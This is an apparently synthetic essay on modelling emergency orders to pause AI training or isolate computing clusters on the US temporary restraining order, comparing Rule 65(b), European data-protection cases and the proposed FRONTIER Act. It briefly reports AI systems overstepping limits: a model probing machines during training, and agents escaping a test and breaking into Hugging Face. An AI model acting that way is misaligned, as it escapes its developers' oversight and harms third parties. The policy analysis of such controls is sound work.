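# Temporary restraining orders as a model for emergency orders to pause AI training or isolate computing clusters

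## How temporary restraining orders work, and what an AI version would do

A temporary restraining order, or TRO, is a short-term court order that forbids or requires certain conduct until the court can hold a fuller hearing. Judges grant one when waiting would allow harm that a later judgment could not undo. They can do so within hours, if necessary without first notifying the other side. In 2026 lawmakers in the United States and Britain proposed powers to stop artificial intelligence (AI) systems in an emergency. The TRO is a natural model for such a power because courts have long had to act quickly on one side's account and check it afterwards.

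Suppose an engineer at an AI company calls an official at eleven at night to report that a model still in training has started probing machines it has no reason to access, and that the managers want to let the training continue. The engineer may be right, or may have misread a log. Stopping the training needlessly would cost the company a good deal of money, but failing to stop it when necessary could do far more harm to other people. The official has to decide in the morning, and nobody will have settled the technical question by then. Part of this has already happened inside a company. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on a model called ROME, describes a team meeting urgently early one morning because a firewall had flagged a burst of security violations from its own training servers.

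### From emergency order to final judgment

Courts usually decide what to order at the end of a lawsuit, after both sides have presented their arguments and evidence. *Temporary Blocks* (Goldberg, 2025) gives two examples where waiting that long would defeat the purpose. In one, a former employee threatens to publish a company's trade secrets. In the other, a neighbour plans to cut down a rare old tree on your land. You might win damages a year later, but the secrets would be public and the tree would be gone. Lawyers call harm that a later judgment or payment could not repair "irreparable harm". The orders a court makes in the meantime to prevent it are collectively called "interim relief".

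In US federal courts, the usual sequence has three stages, starting with a TRO that lasts days. A judge may grant it after hearing only the applicant, on whatever evidence the applicant could gather in the time available. The second stage is the preliminary injunction, which a judge can grant only after the other side has had a chance to oppose it. It can stay in force for months or years while the case continues, so the judge examines the case more closely, weighing who is likely to win, the harm to each side and the public interest. The final judgment decides who was right and either makes the restraint permanent or ends it. Both interim orders are meant to preserve the status quo, though the parties may well disagree about what that is.

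The stages can follow each other quickly. When Washington and other states challenged President Trump's 2025 order on birthright citizenship, the court granted a TRO two days after they asked for it and a preliminary injunction two weeks after that. Other TROs from the same weeks did not lead to preliminary injunctions. Goldberg mentions a union challenge to the "fork in the road" offer to federal employees, in which the court granted a TRO, then dissolved it days later after concluding that it had no jurisdiction. In another case, the court extended a TRO that kept the administration from recalling US Agency for International Development staff posted abroad, then refused a preliminary injunction after full briefing and several hearings.

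The TROs in which a judge halted a government action, learned more and then allowed it to proceed are probably the more instructive ones for an emergency power over AI. Nobody had to treat the first order as a finding that the government was in the wrong, because a TRO decides only what happens while the court examines that question.

### Rule 65(b), step by step

Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out the procedure. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies* (2010) prints the rule with the advisory committee's notes. Part (b) covers TROs, and most of it concerns orders made without notice, or *ex parte*, meaning that a judge grants one side's request before the other side has been told about it and had a chance to oppose it.

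The applicant starts by swearing to specific facts, either in an affidavit, which is a written statement under oath, or in a verified complaint, whose contents the plaintiff swears are true. The facts must "clearly show" that immediate and irreparable injury will come before the other side can be heard. Immediacy and irreparability are separate requirements, since an irreparable harm may still be three months away, which leaves time for a proper hearing. In the night-time case, somebody would have to swear to particular log entries and to what they probably mean. The official could not meet either requirement with a general opinion that advanced AI is dangerous.

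The applicant's lawyer must then certify in writing what efforts they made to give notice and why the court should not require it. A 1966 amendment added this step. The committee had seen judges grant TROs without notice when a telephone call to the opposing lawyer would have been feasible, and it wrote in its note that informal notice is better than none.

A court may also act without notice when the opponent would use a warning to defeat the order. Under a 2001 committee note on the seizure of pirated copies, the applicant needs a strong showing that notice would have this effect, and the court should ask whether a less intrusive order would protect the applicant well enough. Both notes apply fairly directly to AI. A large AI company has lawyers available at any hour, so lack of time will seldom excuse a failure to call them. A real fear that someone would copy the model elsewhere before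 the order arrived might excuse it.

If the judge agrees, the order itself has to carry certain things on its face:

- the date and hour of issue;
- a description of the injury, and why it is irreparable;
- the reason for acting without notice.

The court clerk then promptly files the order and enters it in the record, so that a second judge or the restrained party's lawyer can compare it with what later turns out to be true. Part (d) of the rule requires the judge to spell out the terms and to describe the forbidden or required acts in reasonable detail in the order itself, rather than by referring to another document. The order binds only the parties, their officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and anyone acting in concert with them, and only if they actually know of it.

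The judge sets an expiry time no more than 14 days after the order enters the record (until 2009 the maximum was 10). The judge may extend the order once for good cause, for the same length of time, and must put the reasons on the record. Any longer extension needs the restrained party's consent. Under the rule's wording, a company that never consents faces at most 28 days, although in practice some orders have lasted past their limit.

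The court must hold the preliminary injunction hearing at the earliest possible time, ahead of everything on the judge's list except older matters of the same kind. If the party that obtained the TRO does not press for the injunction at that hearing, the court must dissolve the order. The restrained party can also ask the judge to dissolve or change the order before the hearing, on two days' notice to the applicant or less if the court allows, and the judge must decide as promptly as justice requires.

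England and Wales have a close equivalent, the interim injunction without notice. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee rewrote the rules for these injunctions in *The Civil Procedure (Amendment) Rules 2025*, with effect from 6 April 2025. The applicant must give good reasons for not giving notice and must still try to alert the other side unless secrecy is essential. The order must normally set a return date for a further hearing that the other side can attend.

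### What an AI order would act on

A TRO to protect a tree orders a person not to cut it down. An AI order would likewise restrict a company, but the conduct at issue would be a computation, which takes a few terms to describe.

A model is made up of numbers called weights. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill on the most powerful AI models, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns an input into an output. A training run is the continuous computation that adjusts the weights. The software feeds the model a batch of examples, measures the error in its outputs, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats with the next batch. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights according to the model's score. The ROME team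 traced its alarms to this phase, in which the model could run code and use tools, so a model can act in the world during training.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run's state from which the run can resume. Engineers already save checkpoints regularly because hardware fails. Checkpoints make a pause plausible as an interim measure, because a company that stops at one loses time and the use of expensive machines but keeps its work up to that point.

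A cluster is a group of connected computers that work together on such a job. Lawmakers have tried to pin this down with numbers. The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a Senate bill that never became law, covered sets of machines on one site with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. The FRONTIER Act counts a model as "frontier" once its developer has spent more than 10²⁶ operations on training it. Dividing the second number by the first gives a sense of scale:

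10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

No cluster runs at its theoretical maximum. At 40 per cent of that maximum, a respectable rate for a large run, the same work takes about 29 days, though a bigger cluster would be quicker. The 14 days of a TRO are therefore a long time in a training run of this size, even though they are short compared with a lawsuit. If a court took 14 days to grant the order, half the run might already be over.

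Pausing a training run and isolating a cluster are different remedies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes restrictions on training from restrictions on inference (running an existing model) and post-training (adjusting a model after its main training run). If a dangerous system is already trained, stopping the next training run does little about it. Isolation is the remedy for that situation. The company cuts the cluster off from outside networks or users and keeps the data on it intact.

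An incident from July 2026 shows why an emergency power would need to cover both pausing training and isolating computing clusters. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article on how legal systems halt dangerous technology, recounts how some 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an internal test onto the open internet. About 700 of them broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An order to pause a training run would not have covered the agents, because OpenAI was testing them, but an order to isolate the machines they ran on might have worked. Timing would still have been a problem, because no official could have known whom to order to do what until the source was identified. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later.

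### The proposal

An AI version of the TRO would follow the same basic procedure as the court order. A judge or other authorised decision-maker could order a company to pause a training run or isolate a cluster if sworn, specific evidence showed that waiting for a full hearing risked irreparable harm. The order would expire automatically at a stated time. Before then, whoever had requested it would have to defend it at a prompt adversarial hearing, where the company could see the evidence, answer it and present its own. If they failed to justify the order or did not appear, the company could resume. Two US bills of July 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, contain parts of this design. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that Lieu still wanted the AI Kill Switch Act passed before the session ended.

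In the night-time case, the official would spend the first hours backing up the phone call with a signed statement from the engineer, the log entries and perhaps a second opinion from someone outside the company. Someone would also call the company's lawyers. By morning there might be an order telling the company to save a checkpoint, halt that one run, preserve the logs and leave its other work alone. Two days later, the company could contest the order before the decision-maker with its own engineers and its own reading of the logs. If a misconfigured firewall had caused the alarm, the run would restart from the checkpoint a few days late.

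The design borrows speed, narrowness, expiry and a later hearing from the TRO, and these features depend on each other. A quick decision based on one side's evidence will sometimes be wrong, which is tolerable mainly because the order covers only one training run and soon expires. The later hearing also helps a company much more if it has lost a week than if it has lost a year and its customers.

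People who worry about the abuse of emergency powers can point to a recent case in which a government acted quickly, with few of a TRO's safeguards. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its newest models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. As Perez recounts, the government did not publish the directive and has not stated its legal basis, and an Axios headline put the deadline for compliance at 90 minutes. Anthropic's public model returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the directive, which is five days longer than a TRO can last unless a judge extends it.

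Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, and asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rule 65(b) would have required a sworn account of the danger, a written reason for any lack of notice, and an expiry time that Anthropic could read on the first day. It would not have established whether the government's technical concern was sound.

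I think the expiry matters most to such critics because a TRO ends if nobody acts. An ordinary emergency measure stays in force until somebody with the power to end it does so, and that person has little reason to hurry, since lifting it too early is more likely to end a career than lifting it too late. To keep a TRO in place, the government has to keep coming back with reasons, and each time the other side has had longer to prepare. People who mainly fear that officials will act too late can also like the expiry, since an official who knows that a mistaken order will last only days may be readier to act on incomplete evidence.

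There is serious doubt about how far this approach would work. Perez argues that existing legal institutions are weakest against catastrophic harms that unfold too quickly for courts or agencies to build a record. A TRO partly addresses this because a judge can grant it on limited evidence and hear more afterwards. But officials still need some evidence in time to apply, and nearly all the evidence about a training run is on the company's own machines. The official in the opening case would have had nothing to swear to if no one had called.

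## What courts and regulators can already order, and who can ask

An official who has an engineer's signed statement and log entries still cannot simply ask a judge to stop a training run. A temporary restraining order is a remedy, so a court grants one only within a lawsuit, to someone who claims that the other side is breaking a law or is about to. Judges have no general power to forbid dangerous activities. The official therefore needs a "cause of action", which is the right to sue over a particular wrong, before the evidence is of any use in court.

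The applicant also needs standing, which means a personal injury that the defendant is causing or about to cause and that the court can remedy. On 4 March 2026, Seth Brunell asked the Vermont Superior Court for a TRO without notice to stop OpenAI from altering one of its models. He said that he had found four autonomous beings in the software and that the update would harm or destroy them. The judge refused the same evening, in *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026). The judge did not decide whether the beings existed, because Brunell had no legal right to sue on their behalf even if they did. His own loss appeared to be some income from using the platform, which money could replace.

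Someone who fears an AI catastrophe has a more ordinary version of Brunell's problem, because a danger that threatens everyone equally is hard to present as an injury to one person, especially before anything has happened.

Finally, the court needs jurisdiction over the defendant. In 2025, Sumi Kim sued OpenAI and eight other companies and universities in a federal court in Virginia. Kim alleged that they had intruded on and tried to reverse-engineer a system called ResonanceOS, and asked for a TRO. In its reply of 16 September, OpenAI (2025) argued that the court had no power over it because it was registered in Delaware, had its head office in California, and was not accused of doing anything in Virginia. It also argued that Kim could not sue for copyright infringement without a registered copyright, and that the "registration number" in the complaint was only the case number of an application.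 Kim listed "Ethical destabilization of public trust in AI collaboration" among the irreparable harms, but OpenAI said there were no facts to support this.

These were one side's arguments, but anyone could check the point about registration in a public catalogue. On 6 October, another defendant, X Corp. (2025), was still asking the court to dismiss the case.

Applicants with a more conventional injury have got orders quickly. A woman whose former boyfriend had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her applied to a San Francisco court in Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), dated Friday 10 April. The following Monday the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Cameo, which sells personalised celebrity videos, won a TRO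 against OpenAI in a dispute over its name, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (2025).

Both applicants asked for narrow orders. By contrast, Elon Musk and his company xAI sought a preliminary injunction against a range of OpenAI's business activities, on antitrust and state-law grounds. The US District Court for the Northern District of California refused in its *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*. Halting a training run would be a much bigger request than locking one account, and the applicant would need a claim that justified it.

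### Who could sue over a dangerous training run in the United States

Congress has not made it unlawful to train a model just because it is dangerous. Anyone who wanted a TRO against a training run would have to show that the danger falls under a law that legislators wrote for another purpose.

A company whose machines the model had broken into would probably have the clearest claim. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, lets a victim of unauthorised access sue for an injunction as well as damages. Hugging Face suffered such an intrusion in July 2026. But the Act covers people who gain access knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI could have argued that nobody there meant the agents to leave the test. The Act also requires damage or loss, so the claim generally arises only after the model has broken in. Even then, a judge might forbid further intrusions but see no reason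 to stop the training.

State attorneys general do not need to show a personal injury because they sue on behalf of the public. They can sue for public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as the right to clean water. States have made this claim against polluters and, with mixed results, against opioid makers. An attorney general who used it against a training run that had not yet hurt anybody would have to show that the harm was imminent, likely and grave.

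California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law for frontier AI. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. If they don't, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 itself gives no one the power to seek an injunction against training.

Such an order may be available indirectly through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to forbid any unlawful business practice. The attorney general could argue that ignoring a published safety framework is such a practice. In the night-time case, the official would have a real claim if the company's framework promised to halt a run when a model started probing other machines. But if the framework promised only to assess the risk, the company could probably say that it was doing so.

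Under SB 53, the engineer has a more direct route to a judge than the official does. Employees responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents can ask for a temporary injunction if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a catastrophic danger. The injunction would protect the engineer's job but would not stop the training.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The original prohibition applied to deployment, so a developer could have argued that it did not cover a model still in training.

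The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can already seek TROs. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets it ask a federal court for one when it has reason to believe that a company is violating, or is about to violate, a law the FTC enforces. Unless the FTC is suing for a permanent injunction, it must then start its own administrative case within 20 days at most, or the court's order ends.

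The FTC's consumer protection powers are hard to apply to a model still in training, because it has no customers yet. The FTC can act against deceptive practices, which might cover a company that had assured its customers it would pause in these circumstances and then did not. It can also act against unfair practices, but only if they cause or are likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, thought the government might use the FTC's powers to track AI development but was unlikely to use them to license it.

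The US Attorney General sues on behalf of the federal government, usually under a statute that authorizes an injunction. In cases against botnets, the Justice Department has relied on laws against fraud and illegal interception. In 1979 it obtained a TRO under the Atomic Energy Act to keep the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government could use that Act against an AI company only if the danger involved secret nuclear weapons data.

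A government lawyer with no suitable statute might turn to *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against railway strikers without relying on a specific statute. The Court reasoned that the government could sue to remove obstructions to interstate commerce and the mail. The lawyer could argue that a model escaping onto the internet threatens commerce in a similar way, but would be asking a judge to extend an old and contested precedent overnight, on evidence the judge had no time to test.

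Some federal powers do not require a lawsuit at all. Bullock and colleagues surveyed these in July 2024, looking for ways to track and license advanced AI without new legislation. Three are relevant to an emergency:

- Section 606(c) of the Communications Act authorises the seizure or shutdown of electronic "devices" in a national emergency, possibly including computers and servers. Bullock and colleagues considered its use unlikely.
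- The Export Administration Regulations require licences for some exports of goods, software and data. The government was already using them on AI, and Bullock and colleagues expected it to use them further.
- The Defense Production Act lets the President demand information from companies, give some contracts priority and allocate resources for national defence.

Section 606(c) comes closest to a power to isolate a cluster, though it does not require the sworn evidence or early hearing that a TRO does. The Defense Production Act did the most for oversight of training. The Biden administration used it from January 2024 to make companies report their large training runs, until President Trump revoked the underlying executive order a year later. Such reports could help an official learn of a dangerous run in time, but they would not stop it. Critics objected that the Act is about production,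 not restriction, an argument that Bullock and colleagues found legally dubious. They still concluded that existing powers could not support a full oversight regime.

### Regulators against training in Ireland and Italy

European regulators can intervene more easily because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies to training on personal data. If a company trains a model on people's posts, a regulator can object to the training itself while it is happening.

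In August 2024, the Irish Data Protection Commission took the social network X to court for using its European users' public posts, since 7 May, to train Grok, an AI model. The Commission told the court that X had refused to stop or to delay the next version of Grok, according to The Irish Times' *Irish watchdog takes court action against Twitter over AI user data* (2024). The Commission was X's lead regulator for the whole EU because X has its European base in Dublin.

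The Commission relied on section 134 of Ireland's *Data Protection Act 2018*, which closely resembles a TRO. When the Commission sees an urgent need to protect people's rights, it can ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit the processing of personal data. Normally it must notify the company first. If it considers an immediate stop necessary, it can apply without notice, on a sworn affidavit, for an interim order lasting at most seven working days. The order takes effect as soon as the company learns of it, and someone from the Commission can tell the company in person and produce a copy. The Commission must also serve the affidavit as soon as practicable, so the company can see the evidence against it.

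The Commission gave X short notice. The case came before the judge on Tuesday 6 August, and by Thursday X had agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. The case was the first use of section 134, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). On 4 September the court closed the case after X made the undertaking permanent. The judge had accepted that the matter was urgent even though the training had started three months earlier. In remarks that the Data Protection Commission (2024) published, she pointed out that X had taken months to introduce safeguards it seemed to accept were necessary, and was training Grok on data from that period.

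Two days is fast enough to affect a training run that lasts a month, but the Commission obtained only an undertaking about a set of data. xAI, the developer of Grok, released Grok-2 within a week of that undertaking. If the worry had been that Grok was dangerous, removing some European posts from its training would have done almost nothing to reduce the danger. The court also did not decide whether the training had been lawful. On the day the case closed, the Commission put the general legal questions to the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, and the Board did not answer until December.

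Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted even faster because it did not have to go to court. OpenAI had no base in the EU in 2023 and therefore no lead regulator, so any national authority could act against it. On 30 March that year the Garante's president, acting alone under an internal rule for urgent cases, ordered a temporary limit on OpenAI's processing of personal data. The other members ratified the decision on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

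Italy's order against ChatGPT was based on Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which lets a regulator limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. The order took effect when OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to explain itself, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy, and the regulator then offered to suspend the order if the company made certain changes by 30 April. OpenAI reopened the service on 28 April after making enough of these changes, including a form Europeans could use to keep their chats out of training, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

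Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) records that the authority had objected to the use of personal data in training, to false statements about people in ChatGPT's answers, and to the lack of any age check on a service meant for users over 13. These were good reasons to restrict a consumer service in Italy, but they would not have helped much against a training run on American machines that was unsafe for some other reason.

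The Garante moved faster still against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. It asked DeepSeek about its data on 28 January 2025, and the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante ordered an immediate limit on the processing of Italian users' data. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores by then. An order like this can keep an app out of a country's app stores, but it cannot force the company to stop a training run in Hangzhou.

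### Germany's attempts to stop Meta

Meta first planned to train its AI on European users' public Facebook and Instagram posts in June 2024. It postponed the plan for nearly a year under informal pressure from the Irish regulator and others, without any court order. In April 2025 Meta announced that the training would begin on 27 May. The Irish regulator had obtained extra safeguards and did not forbid it.

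A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April and applied to the Cologne Higher Regional Court for an injunction on 12 May. It argued that the matter was urgent because data is hard to remove from an AI model once it has gone in, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. The court heard both sides on 22 May and rejected the application the next day, eleven days after the filing and four days before Meta's AI training was due to start.

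The judges thought the training was probably lawful. The GDPR lets a company use personal data without consent if it needs the data for a legitimate interest and the interests of the people affected do not outweigh that interest. The court found that Meta needed large amounts of data, that the posts were already public, and that users could object. It also gave weight to the Irish regulator's decision not to intervene.

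For an interim injunction, the German court needed to find the facts only somewhat more likely than not, which is a lower standard than in a normal case. Max Schrems, the privacy campaigner, said afterwards in noyb's *Meta AI* (2025) that an applicant has to prove much more for an interim injunction than in a normal case. The law was the harder problem, because the judges had to interpret unsettled EU rules within days and could not refer the questions to the European Court of Justice in urgent proceedings.

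The court's reasoning about irreversibility bears on emergency orders over AI more generally. On the day the training was to start, the Hamburg data protection authority warned in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (HmbBfDI, 2025) that nobody could remove the influence of training data from a model with current technology. The Cologne judges accepted that later deletion was possible only to a limited extent. But Meta had told them that it would leave a person's data out of future training on request, so that the information would gradually fade, and they considered that this reduced the danger of irreversible harm. If a promise about future training runs can weaken a claim of irreparable harm from the current one, companies will presumably make such promises often.

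The judges also declined to weigh harms the model might cause once it was running, such as disinformation and manipulation. They said these were not yet foreseeable enough and left them for separate proceedings. That was reasonable in a privacy case, but in an AI emergency, what the model might do would be the whole reason for the application.

The ruling was final in the urgent proceedings, though the consumer organisation could still bring a full case. By the time a court decided that case, the posts would have been part of the model's training data for months or years. Refusing an emergency order, like granting one, can therefore decide much of a dispute in practice.

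A Dutch foundation tried again in Schleswig-Holstein, applying on 27 June, a month after the training had started. On 12 August, the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) held that the case was no longer urgent, because Meta had announced its plans on 14 April and the foundation could have applied before the training began. The court did not rule on whether the training was lawful. A group that objected to a frontier training run announced months ahead would have the same problem if it waited until the run had started. The official in the night-time case would have a stronger claim to urgency, because the alarming behaviour was new.

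### The EU's urgency procedure and the AI Act

While the Cologne case was under way, the Hamburg authority tried the urgency procedure in Article 66 of the GDPR. Normally the lead regulator decides, which for Meta is the Irish one, but Article 66 lets another national regulator act at once when people's rights urgently need protection. That regulator's measures apply only in its own country and for no more than three months. It can also ask the European Data Protection Board for an urgent binding decision, which the Board must adopt within two weeks.

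Hamburg's data protection authority sent Meta a formal letter inviting its response. The procedure could have made Meta stop training on German users' older data for up to three months (Brandstätter, 2025, *Meta could be asked by Hamburg DPA to pause AI training*). On 27 May, four days after the Cologne ruling, the authority decided not to go ahead. It said that regulators should take a consistent European approach and that an urgent measure for Germany alone was not suitable (Digital Policy Alert, *Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information order against initiating*). Hamburg's commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, told Computer Weekly that he still thought the training should stop and that he expected the European Court of Justice to decide the matter (*Meta AI training will be challenged at Europe’s highest court*).

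An order that applies in only one country is poorly suited to stopping a training run. A company can exclude German users' posts from the training data, but the computation can't be divided by country. If the run itself were the danger, only an order covering all of it would help, and Article 66 does not give one country's regulator the power to issue one.

The complaints in these European cases were all about people's data, but the EU's AI Act addresses dangerous models directly. The European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a "systemic risk" in the EU. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer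 that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 is designed for slower problems than the one in the night-time case. The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer commitments, and the article sets no deadline in hours or days for any step. Restriction, withdrawal and recall also apply to models already on the market, and the Act largely exempts research, testing and development before that point.

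The Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission may therefore know about a large run well before the model is released. If an engineer called the Commission late at night about such a run, an official might be able to look it up but would have no clear power to pause it by morning.

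## The emergency powers over AI proposed in 2026, compared with court procedure

Three proposals from 2026 would let one member of the government act quickly against a dangerous AI system. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would give such a power to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give one to the Secretary of Homeland Security. In Britain, an amendment called new clause 12 (NC12) would let ministers give themselves the power to shut down data centres.

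Sponsors introduced both American bills on 23 July 2026, the same month as the break-in at Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees that day. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. Bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

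The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill in 2024 that would have created a federal agency to license the most powerful AI systems, with emergency powers to stop dangerous work on them. The group published another model bill in 2025. The bills of July 2026 keep an emergency power but do not require developers to get a licence.

### What the Secretary of Commerce could order

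Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Development includes training, and internal use covers a model the company runs but has not released. The Secretary could therefore use section 8 to pause a training run or isolate a cluster.

The order can apply only to particular users, purposes or channels of access, or only while a certain safeguard is missing. In the night-time case, the Secretary could forbid the company from running the model on any machine with an outside connection, without restricting anything else.

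The U.S. House of Representatives bill sets a high threshold for harm. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The model must also do one of the following in that incident:

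- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A model that probes other machines may be starting a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. The Secretary would still need some reason to think this could lead to harm on the required scale, and the engineer's log entries might not provide one.

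The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk must exist now or soon, but the harm could be months away. Under Rule 65, the injury itself must be so close that it would occur before the other side could be heard. The bill's notice rules partly make up for this looser standard, because a Secretary who has months to act could not justify failing to contact the company first.

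The definition of a frontier model also has a gap, because it covers only a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. For the first 29 days of a run on the example cluster, the company could argue that it has no frontier model for the Secretary to suspend. The drafters probably did not intend this, since their definition of a frontier *developer* includes a company that has only started training. The argument would also fail early in the largest runs, because a run of 10²⁷ operations passes the threshold when it is a tenth complete, probably before reinforcement learning begins. But a company's lawyers could raise it on the first night, and Congress could close the gap by adding a few words about models still in training.

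The Secretary may hear of the danger from an independent verification organisation, a type of licensed auditor that the bill would create. If the auditor concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. A developer would have to hire an auditor only if it had revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. For other developers, the Secretary would depend on the company's own reports or on someone like the engineer. The Secretary would have no duty to act on a referral, and section 8 includes no power to demand the logs.

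### A provisional order, day by day

The FRONTIER Act's counterpart to a TRO is the provisional order. The Secretary can issue one on a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists, without sworn evidence and before making the written finding of facts and reasons that a longer order requires.

The order must identify the model, describe the source of the risk with reasonable particularity, and give a timeline for compliance. It must also state what would lead the Secretary to lift it and describe any fix the company could make to remove the danger. A TRO contains nothing like this last part, which would help a company a good deal. If its engineers know on the first day that the government is worried about one network connection, they can start work on it before anyone has argued about the law.

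Before issuing the order, the Secretary must give the company notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The Secretary can skip these steps only if the danger is too close to allow them, and must then explain why in writing, deliver the explanation with the order, and promptly afterwards offer the company a chance to fix the problem. Unlike Rule 65, section 8 makes no exception for a company that would use the warning to defeat the order. If the Secretary wanted to skip notice for fear that someone at the company would copy the weights elsewhere, the Secretary would have to argue that the likely copying made the catastrophe itself imminent.

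If the Secretary's staff deliver the order on day 0, the longest possible sequence runs like this:

- **Day 0:** the order takes effect on delivery.
- **Day 3:** the Secretary must have sent a copy to the relevant committees of Congress.
- **Day 10:** the company's last chance to ask for a hearing.
- **Day 40:** the latest date for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide, if the company asked on day 10.
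- **Day 45:** the provisional order lapses, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order.
- **Day 135:** a final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it.

The company can shorten the provisional order by requesting a hearing early. If it asks on day 0, the Secretary must decide by day 30, and the order lapses seven days after the decision, by day 37 at the latest. If it waits until day 10, the decision can come as late as day 40. Seven more days would run to day 47, so the order would end at its 45-day limit instead. If the company never asks, the Secretary can issue a final order without a hearing from day 11.

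The Secretary has a strong reason to decide on time, because a final order can be issued only while a provisional order is in force and only after the Secretary has decided any request for a hearing. A Secretary who has not decided by day 45 loses both the provisional order and the chance to issue a final one. The bill also forbids a second provisional order against substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different. Rule 65 puts much the same pressure on a party that has obtained a TRO.

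At the hearing, the Secretary must show the company all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The company can also apply to the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. If a misconfigured firewall caused the alarm, applying is probably the better route, since the company could have an answer by day 14 instead of day 30. The Secretary must lift the order if the company has met the order's conditions or the danger has passed.

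A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time based on current facts. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, describes this as renewal "only on a fresh finding". This requirement constrains a Secretary who would otherwise let an order continue out of caution, but the Secretary who makes the new finding also made the previous one.

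### When a court can look at it

The FRONTIER Act departs furthest from court procedure in its limits on judicial review. Until the Secretary issues a final order, no court may review, limit or suspend the provisional one. The only exception is for a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the bill, violates the Constitution. A company that argues only that the Secretary misread a log therefore cannot challenge the provisional order in court before the final order is issued.

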